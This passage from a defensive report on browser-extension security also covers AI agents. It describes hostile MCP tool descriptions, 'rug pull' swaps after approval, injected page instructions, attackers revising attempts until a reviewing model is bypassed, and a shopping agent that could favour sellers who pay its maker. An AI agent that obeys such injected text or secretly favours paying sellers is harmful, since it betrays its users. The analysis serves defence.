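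The researchers admitted that a dishonest translation service could still collect text from every page, but under their design the user would have to trust only one address. The same design would do little against a dishonest maker of a web agent, because an agent normally sends the pages it reads to a server that its maker runs or has chosen.

### What a review covers

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes two checks that Google makes before publishing an extension. Machine-learning systems examine the extension for suspicious behavior and possible policy violations, then an employee looks at its images, description and public policies. Depending on the results, Google may also review the code more thoroughly. It therefore seems that many extensions are published without a person reading their code.

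A review covers one version of an extension at one time, and the extension may become malicious after Google approves it. Google therefore keeps checking published extensions and compares what they do with their stated purpose. If it finds a severe risk, it removes the extension from the store and disables it in every browser that has it.

The prospect of review may also affect how malicious developers write their manifests. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that honest extensions often used a single pattern covering all websites. Malicious ones more often listed many addresses one by one, and a quarter of them listed at least 198. The researchers suspect that the developers wanted to avoid the closer review that a request for all websites brings. One family of more than 1,000 similar extensions accounts for part of this difference, so it may be weaker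 evidence about malicious developers in general than it appears.

### Pages built as bait

A malicious extension may do nothing until the user opens a particular page, such as one site's login page, so a reviewer who opens a few ordinary pages would see nothing wrong. Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues built a system to provoke such extensions into acting and ran 48,332 extensions through it (*Hulk*, 2014).

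The system, called Hulk, opened addresses that it found in each extension's manifest and code, along with popular sites that malicious extensions often target. It also used bait pages called HoneyPages, which adapted to whatever the extension looked for. If an extension looked for a password field, the page created one, and Hulk recorded what the extension did with it. To test extensions that respond to web addresses instead of page contents, Hulk simulated requests to a million popular sites, which took less than 10 seconds per extension on average.

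Hulk then applied rules that labeled an extension malicious for actions such as taking passwords, recording keystrokes or stopping the user from uninstalling it. Loading a script from an outside server counted only as suspicious, since legitimate extensions did this too.

Hulk labeled 130 extensions malicious and 4,712 suspicious. Of the malicious ones, 56 prevented the user from removing them and 39 took passwords from forms. The rules also produced errors. One extension, which had eight users, allowed only a single open tab. This kept Hulk from opening the browser's extension settings, so Hulk counted the extension as preventing removal.

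The suspicious group is so large partly because Hulk could not obtain all the code. Many extensions fetched scripts from a server, and a server can detect an analysis system and send it harmless code. Others requested files that no longer existed. One shopping extension, installed in 5.6 million browsers, injected code into every page its users visited.

Some abuse was also hard to classify. An extension with 1.8 million users replaced the advertisements on web pages with its own. Kapravelos and colleagues called this a gray area because it cheats website owners more than users. Other extensions secretly added their author's referral code when the user visited a shop, so the shop paid the author a commission. A shopping agent could similarly favor sellers that pay its maker, and the user might never notice.

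The permissions requested by benign extensions did not differ significantly from those requested by malicious and suspicious ones. A decade later, Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions requested more browser functions, a median of four compared with one for benign ones, but mostly the same kinds. A long list of permissions may justify a closer look, but it doesn't show what the developer intends.

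### A high detection rate and 50 million users

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) presents Google's results from WebEval, its system for detecting malicious extensions. Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted to the store. WebEval had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Even so, fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection infected more than 50 million users.

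These results are compatible because a detection rate counts each extension once, however many people use it. If a store catches 965 of 1,000 malicious extensions submitted to it, and the other 35 have 100 users each, they affect 3,500 people. If one of the 35 instead has five million users, the detection rate is still 96.5%, but more than a thousand times as many people are affected.

Extension use is very concentrated. Hsu and colleagues found that about 64% of extensions in the Chrome store had fewer than 100 users, while 0.27% had more than a million. The extensions that WebEval missed averaged more than 500,000 users.

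An extension that Google removes after 25 minutes has hardly any chance to attract users, but one that escapes detection can keep gaining them for months. Catching even more of the obvious malware would therefore do little to reduce total harm. Reviewing extensions again as they become popular would probably help more.

Like any detection rate, the 96.5% figure also leaves out malware that nobody recognized, which matters more for abuse that users don't notice. Jagpal and colleagues found that criminals who used extensions made their money from web traffic and tracking, not from email spam or bank theft. The attacks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues had demonstrated were possible but not typical of hostile extensions.

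### Almost 350 million users, or under 1% of installs

Hsu and colleagues studied the Chrome store's history from July 2020 to May 2023. They counted 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking store policies, and added 184 that other researchers had found to be vulnerable. Together these extensions had over 346 million users, 280 million of whom had installed one containing malware.

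Google gave a much more reassuring figure in June 2024, when it said that less than 1% of installs from the store that year had included malware. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

Google's figure is a share of all installs over a few months. The 346 million figure is a total over about three years, and it counts someone with three problem extensions three times. It also includes 66 million users whose extensions broke a policy or had a vulnerability, which Google's figure excludes.

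A small share of installs can still affect many people. In 2023, the extensions in the store had over 1.6 billion active users, again counting a person once for each extension. One percent of that would be 16 million. Google did not say how many installs its percentage covered, so outsiders can't convert it into a number of users.

Google's figure also covers only malware it had already found. Malicious extensions in the study by Hsu and colleagues stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. If that was still typical in 2024, Google had not yet found much of the malware people installed in the first half of the year. The true share was therefore probably higher than Google reported, though it may still have been below 1%.

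An average of 380 days seems to conflict with Google's claim that it removed half of all malware within 25 minutes. The two studies cover different years, but the way they collected data probably explains more of the gap. Hsu and colleagues used records from a service that checks the store once a day, which would miss most extensions that lasted only minutes, so their average mainly describes malware that Google didn't catch quickly. Google removed one such extension for malware eight and a half years after its last update in 2013.

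### Warnings the store could use

User ratings turned out to be a poor warning of malicious extensions, though Carlini and colleagues had suggested in 2012 that they might help. About half of the malicious extensions that Hsu and colleagues studied had no ratings. The rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as benign extensions. Fake reviews may explain some of this, but users probably also didn't know anything was wrong.

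A developer's record is more useful. Developers who had published at least one malicious extension had published almost five on average. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 others in the store.

Copied code can also help reviewers find extensions that break the rules. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with the same background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates in early 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. The researchers concluded that Google was not comparing extensions' code, since finding one violation should have led it to check the other eight.

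However, matching code doesn't prove bad intent. In the largest group, 1,397 extensions shared a background script that their developers had probably copied from a tutorial. Even a malicious script may be harmless without the permissions it needs. Hsu and colleagues found a benign extension that had the same code as a malicious one but lacked two of the malicious extension's permissions. A match should therefore prompt a closer review rather than automatic removal.

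### Detectors that work on last year's malware

In *It's not Easy* (2025), Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues tested whether machine learning could find malicious extensions. They used 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malicious and 63,598 that they presumed to be benign. One classifier examined an extension's source code, another used metadata such as the number of files and how many other extensions the developer had published, and a third combined both.

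In the laboratory, all three classifiers labeled about 98% of extensions correctly. But the researchers had split their collection at random into training and test sets, so both contained malware from the same years. They then repeated the experiment without any extensions from 2023 in the training set.

| Classifier | Malware missed, last updated before 2023 | Malware missed, published or updated in 2023 |
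|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| Source code | 6.1% | 78.5% |
| Combined | 3.8% | 66.2% |

The classifiers failed on newer malware because they had learned the traits of older malicious extensions. In 2021 and 2022, the word "wallpaper" in a store listing was one of the combined classifier's most useful features, because many malicious extensions at the time offered wallpapers. By 2023 it was no longer among the top five. The arrival of Manifest V3 caused a similar problem. The combined classifier caught only 16% of malicious V3 extensions in 2021, when its training data contained none, and 45% the next year.

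Regular retraining helps, and the best returns came from retraining each month on 15 newly labeled extensions, chosen because the classifier was unsure about them. Someone has to label even these few correctly, and the researchers sometimes spent hours on a single extension.

False alarms were the other difficulty. The researchers ran their three classifiers on 35,462 extensions from 2023, and all three flagged 1,131 of them. Before the researchers began checking these by hand, Google had already removed 28 for malware. The researchers examined another 200 and found that 40 were malicious, while the other 160 were false alarms or impossible to confirm. The classifiers had therefore found at least 68 malicious extensions that had passed Google's review, with over 13 million users between them. But a store that removed every flagged extension would also have punished many honest developers.

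Ordinary antivirus products did far worse. Rosenzweig and colleagues submitted the 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 security products. Only 293 triggered a warning from any product. A company that relies on such products to check its employees' extensions would miss nearly all the malware Google has already identified.

The classifiers in this study used random forests, a fairly old technique that combines many simple decision trees. A current language model that reads the code might recognize new kinds of malware better. But it would also read the comments and text in the code, which a hostile author could use to influence its review.

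### Two campaigns from 2026

Malicious extensions still reach large numbers of people. On October 29, Tuckner (2026) reported in *Searchjacked* that 319 extensions with 13.4 million users were hijacking searches to collect referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. The extensions, which included fake PDF and search tools, sent searches through servers their operators controlled, so the operators could see what people searched for (Arntz, 2026, *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*). The investigation was still going on the next day, according to Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users*, so the count may have grown.

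This campaign closely resembles the abuse that Google described in 2015, because its operators made money from ordinary web traffic. The extensions averaged about 42,000 users each. An operator who spreads users over hundreds of extensions loses little when a store finds and removes one, unless the store also looks for the others.

In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported a much smaller campaign that was more dangerous to each victim. It used 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension to steal login details and empty cryptocurrency wallets. The extensions had 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). The search campaign had more than 160 times as many, but someone whose searches went through the wrong server has probably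 lost much less than someone whose savings are gone. The number of users is a better measure of harm than the number of extensions, but it doesn't reflect this difference.

### Registries of tools and skills for agents

Agents can gain new abilities from registries, which are public catalogs of tools and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. As with extensions, the author is often a stranger, so a registry's operator faces the same choice as an extension store's about whose work to accept.

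The methods that stores use to review extensions should work reasonably well on the code in a tool or skill, but they may not work on the plain-language parts. An extension's store description may mislead a person, but it doesn't change what the code does. A tool's description goes into the model's input, where the model may follow it as an instruction. The description may affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, and if the tool's code is harmless, a scan of the code alone would find nothing wrong.

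In the WebMCP tests, attacks using hostile tool descriptions usually succeeded when there was no defense. Those tools came from web pages instead of a registry, but a model processes a description the same way wherever the tool comes from.

Reviewing text is also harder than reviewing code. A reviewer can search code for the names of risky functions, but has no similar list of risky sentences. Skills are meant to give the agent instructions, so a registry can't reject one just for doing so. The reviewer has to judge whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. For example, a skill for preparing expense reports has a good reason to look for receipts in the user's email, but no obvious reason to send the user's other messages anywhere.

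A registry could have a second model read the descriptions. But in the WebMCP tests, an attacker who knew such a model's instructions and could revise failed attempts nearly always got past it. A registry that lets rejected authors resubmit gives them much the same opportunity, especially if it explains the rejection.

Operators could also borrow Hulk's approach by running an agent with the new skill on dummy accounts and watching what the agent does. This would catch some hostile instructions that look harmless when read. But a description may mislead one model and not another, so the result would apply only to the models and skill version tested, at the time of the test.

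## Remote code, updates and hijacked publishers

A store reviews one version of an extension, but the code running in a user's browser months later may be quite different. This can happen in three ways:

- The extension fetches code from a server while it runs, so reviewers never see that code in the package.
- The developer publishes an update, which the browser installs automatically.
- Someone buys or steals control of the extension and publishes an update under the old name.

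Attackers often combine remote code, updates and publisher takeovers. For instance, an attacker may buy an extension and then publish an update that fetches more code from a server. Agents have a similar problem with outside tools, which can change after a user approves them.

### Four bans that would have fixed most flaws

Remote code can be dangerous even when the developer is honest. If an extension loads a script over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker on the same network can replace it. Inline scripts, which sit inside a page's HTML instead of in a separate file, are risky because an attacker can put them in data that the extension inserts as HTML.

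Carlini and colleagues used their review of 100 extensions to estimate what banning such practices would achieve. The table separates HTTP scripts in extension cores from those on websites, and includes the policy that Chrome adopted.

| Restriction | Extensions with flaws fixed | Extensions broken until rewritten | Extensions permanently broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HTTP scripts in the core | 15% | 15% | 0% |
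| No HTTP scripts added to encrypted websites | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| No inline scripts | 15% | 79% | 0% |
| No running text as code | 3% | 30% | 2% |
| No fetching data over HTTP | 17% | 29% | 14% |
| Chrome 18 policy | 27% | 85% | 2% |

Banning HTTP scripts and inline scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. The bans would also have broken 79% of the extensions, but developers could have repaired all of them without major changes. Most of the work would have been moving event handlers, the short scripts that respond to clicks and other events, into separate files. The average extension had seven event handlers, and one had 98.

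The HTTP ban would have been even easier to follow. The 15 extensions with HTTP scripts in their cores loaded them from 13 domains, 10 of which already offered the same script over an encrypted connection. Developers could have packaged the other three scripts with their extensions.

Carlini and colleagues advised against banning the conversion of text to code. A ban would have fixed only three vulnerabilities, and two extensions would have permanently lost core features because they existed partly to run extra scripts that users chose.

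### From optional advice to a mandatory policy

Chrome enforces most of these bans through a content security policy, a set of rules for which scripts a page may run. By early 2012, websites could use such policies and extension developers could opt in. That February, the Chromium Blog post *More secure extensions, by default* announced that Chrome would apply a policy automatically to extensions using the new Manifest V2. By default, these extensions could run scripts only from their own package, and could not use inline scripts or run text as code.

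Carlini and colleagues say their study partly motivated this change. Chrome's policy was slightly stricter than they had recommended and would have removed all 50 core vulnerabilities they found. To avoid suddenly breaking extensions, Chrome let people keep installing old ones and let developers choose when to switch.

The main evidence for a mandatory policy is the 31 extensions whose developers ignored simple precautions. If so many developers skip easy steps when they are optional, more advice probably won't help much.

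Fixing an extension did not keep it safe. When the reviewers checked whether flaws had been repaired, they found that several developers had introduced new ones. Unlike a review, which can't catch mistakes in later versions, the browser's policy applies to every version.

### What Manifest V3 added

Manifest V2 blocked remote code by default, but developers could loosen the policy to allow scripts from outside servers. Manifest V3 removed that option. Google's main concern was now that an author could submit a harmless package for review and have it fetch something else later. Google's *Manifest V3* explains that an extension may execute only JavaScript included in its package, where the store can review it.

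Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files. An extension can still download data, such as a list of settings. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* adds that outside resources must not contain any of the extension's logic. It also forbids developers from building an interpreter for complex remote commands, "even if those commands are fetched as data". Google may reject an extension if reviewers can't determine everything it does.

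There are a few exceptions. Extensions that manage user scripts, the small programs people add to websites, can run code the user supplies if the user has turned on developer mode. An extension can also run remote code through Chrome's debugger, but Chrome then shows a warning bar, and closing it ends the debugging session.

*Manifest V3 Unveiled* tested how well the new platform stopped old malware. Of 517 known malicious extensions automatically converted from V2 to V3, 154 (29.8%) still worked. After a small change that let the extensions load outside scripts, 290 (56%) worked.

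The 29.8% figure makes V3 look more protective than it is, because the automatic conversion could break legitimate extensions too. An attacker who rewrote malicious extensions by hand could probably keep more than 56% of them working. But the researchers counted an extension as working if it loaded and tried to contact a known malicious address, which doesn't prove that it could still do all its original damage.

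A more recent case shows a gap in the ban. QuickLens, an image-search extension with 7,000 users, got a new owner on February 1, 2026, and a malicious update 16 days later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension fetched code from a server and ran it inside the web pages people visited, so the malicious code never appeared in the extension's source files.

V3's policy protects the extension's own pages, but an extension can still change other sites' pages. QuickLens also removed those sites' own security rules. Carlini and colleagues noticed a related limitation in 2012, when browsers could not tell a website's own inline scripts from those an extension had added. The ban therefore makes hidden code harder to use, but reviewers must still look for extensions that get around it.

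### Three takeovers

Attackers can take over an extension that already has users instead of persuading people to install a new one. The cases below differ in how the attackers gained control and how long they kept it.

| Case | Cause | Users | Time from malicious update to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender, 2020–21 | Sale to a new owner | About 2 million | About four months |
| Cyberhaven, 2024 | Employee tricked into authorizing a malicious app | Over 400,000, by an outside estimate | About 25 hours |
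| 19 Chrome and Edge extensions, 2026 | Attackers built 14 and acquired five | 80,000 for the largest | Up to about six months |

Cyberhaven sells software that keeps employees from misusing company data. On December 24, 2024, one of its employees clicked a link in a phishing email aimed at extension developers. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the link led to a real Google page, where the employee unknowingly authorized a malicious app. The app let the attacker publish a new version of Cyberhaven's extension.

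The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Google did not ask for one. In *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, the company's chief executive, Howard Ting (2024), wrote that the attack had compromised the employee's credentials. According to the company's technical analysis, which is probably more reliable on this point, the credentials were not compromised.

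The malicious version passed Google's store review and became active at 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25. Cyberhaven noticed it more than 22 hours later and, according to Ting, removed it within an hour. Ting says the code remained active until 2:50 a.m. on December 26, just over 25 hours in total. The code could steal cookies and logged-in sessions, and the attacker mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts.

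The number of victims is uncertain. SecurityBrief UK cites the security company SquareX's figure of more than 400,000 affected users, but SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) applies a similar figure to several extensions. 400,000 may also be too high for Cyberhaven alone because only browsers that updated while the malicious version was available received it. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the same campaign may have compromised over 30 other extensions with more than 2.6 million users.

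*Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) describes the sale of The Great Suspender, an extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs. Its developer transferred it in June 2020 without publicly identifying the buyer. In October, the new owner released a version that fetched a script from an unrelated server. A few users noticed that this version did not match the public source code, but most of those who investigated removed the extension and did nothing further.

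The new owner published a clean version a month later. Most installations kept the malicious one, apparently because that version had turned off automatic updates. Google forcibly removed the extension on February 4, 2021. Nobody established exactly what the remote script did, partly because the server sent harmless code to people who requested it directly.

The campaign that Zanki reported in August 2026 used both new and acquired extensions. The attackers published clean versions, then added malware once people trusted them. The largest extension, which the attackers had acquired from its original developer, had 70,000 Chrome users and 10,000 Edge users according to CyberInsider, so the whole campaign probably reached more than 80,000 people.

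Google had removed the Chrome version by the time of the August report, but the Edge version was still delivering malware. By September 2, TechSpot reported that both stores had removed the malicious extensions, though users might still need to delete their own copies.

The attack on Cyberhaven ended fastest, probably because an honest publisher was still in charge of the extension and could respond. After an extension is sold, the person who receives complaints may be the attacker.

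### Proof of who published an update

Google has since made stolen accounts less useful. Its store already signed extensions, but it did so automatically for anyone who could upload through the developer's account. *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) describes an option for developers to give the store a public key and keep the matching private key. The store then rejects any upload not signed with the private key.

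This should have stopped the Cyberhaven attacker, assuming the company had stored its key where the malicious app could not reach it. It does not help when a developer sells the key along with the extension. It is also optional, so the developers who most need it may not use it.

Cyberhaven made other changes that could help agent companies. Its security team now has to approve any outside app that asks for access to employees' Google accounts, and gets a notice whenever someone publishes a new version of the extension. The company also planned to host the extension itself and have its desktop software check that nobody had altered it.

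### Automatic updates help both sides

Automatic updates are very useful for fixing security flaws because most users never check for a new version themselves. Cyberhaven used them to send out a clean version of its extension, but the attacker had already used the same system to reach those users.

As text/plain's *Browser Extensions* points out, a browser can install a malicious update without notifying the user. An extension that already has permission to read every page doesn't need to ask for more. Companies can reduce this risk by running their own extension stores and holding back updates until their staff have reviewed them.

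Waiting a few days to install updates would have avoided Cyberhaven's malicious version, but not The Great Suspender's, which lasted four months. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes quickly and delay other updates, although an attacker can describe a malicious update as a security fix.

Stores can also examine what an update changes. In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions. They looked for extensions whose ratings suddenly fell, as might happen when users noticed a malicious update, and confirmed that 45 were malicious. They then compared the code added in the malicious updates with updates to other extensions.

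This uncovered another 143 malicious extensions, 64 of which were still in the store with almost 2.5 million users. A sudden drop in ratings can therefore be a useful warning, unlike the average rating. But the rating method needs plenty of reviews, and only 2,256 extensions had enough.

Comparing versions requires at least two, and 56.8% of the extensions had only one. A long clean history also doesn't prove that an extension is safe. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* describes extensions that stayed clean for years before an update made them malicious.

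### Tools that change after an agent's user approves them

AI products can also change after people start trusting them. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) describes an extension whose early versions collected people's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. Its developer later removed that code, but Netskope detected a new malicious version in July 2026. The extension was still in the Chrome store in August.

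An agent's outside tools can be even easier to change. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024. The tool's provider runs a server that supplies the tool's name, description and input format, and the model reads these to decide how to use the tool. The provider can later replace the description with hostile instructions.

Security researchers call this a "rug pull", and *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the company Invariant Labs with first describing it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that an agent may not detect the change because the software connecting it to a tool often records only that the user approved a particular name or version. If the name stays the same, the software may not check the full description again or ask for new approval.

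*ETDI* describes a hypothetical tool that changes a user's wallpaper every day. After the user approves it, the provider alters it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds, but keeps the same name and version number.

This weakness seems to have persisted. *MCP-38* (2026), a survey of threats to MCP systems, reported in March that client software did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. In April, *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reported that MCP still had no version pinning for tool descriptions. It also says that real attacks on MCP tools have happened, but clear public evidence of one that changed a description after approval is harder to find. The Netskope case is better documented, though it involved an extension's code rather than a tool description.

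Version pinning would address much of the problem. When the user approves a tool, the agent scaffold would save a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's exact contents. Before using the tool again, the scaffold would calculate a new hash and stop if the two didn't match. *MCPGuard* (2025) argues that attacks on MCP tools shift the danger from running code to interpreting text, so the hash should cover the tool's description and input format as well as any code.

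Pinning works best when the tool runs on the user's own computer. If it runs on the provider's server, the scaffold can check the tool's description but usually can't inspect the server's code. *MCP-38* warns that a provider could add a backdoor while leaving the tool's interface unchanged. The provider could also change the tool's output, which the model would also read.

*ETDI* proposes strengthening tool definitions with OAuth and limiting access with policies. A signed definition can show which provider published a change, but a provider that has turned malicious can still sign its changes, so it is worth limiting what a tool can access even when its signature is valid.

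Requiring new approval for every change could also show users too many prompts. The scaffold could show only the words that changed and keep using the old version until the user decides. Those words would be much easier to review than a whole new description, although an attacker might still make several small changes that each look harmless.

An agent's model usually runs on a provider's servers, so even if the agent's tools are pinned, the provider can change how it behaves without publishing a new extension. A company that tests an agent before approving it should therefore record the model version too, and repeat its tests when that version changes.

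### Whether a web page counts as remote code

There is a more difficult comparison between remote code and the pages an agent reads. The argument goes like this:

1. Remote code is dangerous because it arrives after review and can change what a program does.
2. A web page also arrives after review, and its text can change what an agent does.
3. A page is therefore remote code for an agent, and banning remote code would mean banning the agent from reading the web.

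Google's policy partly supports this argument, because it prohibits interpreters for remote commands even when those commands arrive as data. An agent's model can act much like such an interpreter if it follows instructions on a page. Google's rules don't mention this case, and its store offers several web agents. One possible justification for allowing them is that the extension's package contains the code for clicking and typing, and the model only determines when that code runs. Agents that work through Chrome's debugger may also fall under an existing exception.

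The comparison is weaker when it comes to how likely an attack is to succeed. A browser runs a valid script every time, whereas current models reject most injected instructions. Page text also can't give an agent new abilities by itself, but if the agent can already read email and open any website, an attacker may not need any.

The third step is the weakest because banning remote code doesn't require banning remote data. When Carlini and colleagues proposed banning inline scripts, they still allowed extensions to display untrusted text, as long as the browser didn't run it. Similarly, a developer could let an agent read a price on a page without letting the page decide which site the agent visits next. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads partly achieves this.

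An agent would still be unable to do tasks such as following the instructions on a help page, much as a ban on running text as code would have permanently broken two extensions. Other tasks need only facts from the page.

Agents could handle the difficult cases with an exception like Chrome's for user scripts. The user could allow one help page to direct the agent for a single task, preferably in a browser profile without logins. A page the agent opens only to check a price would not need that permission.
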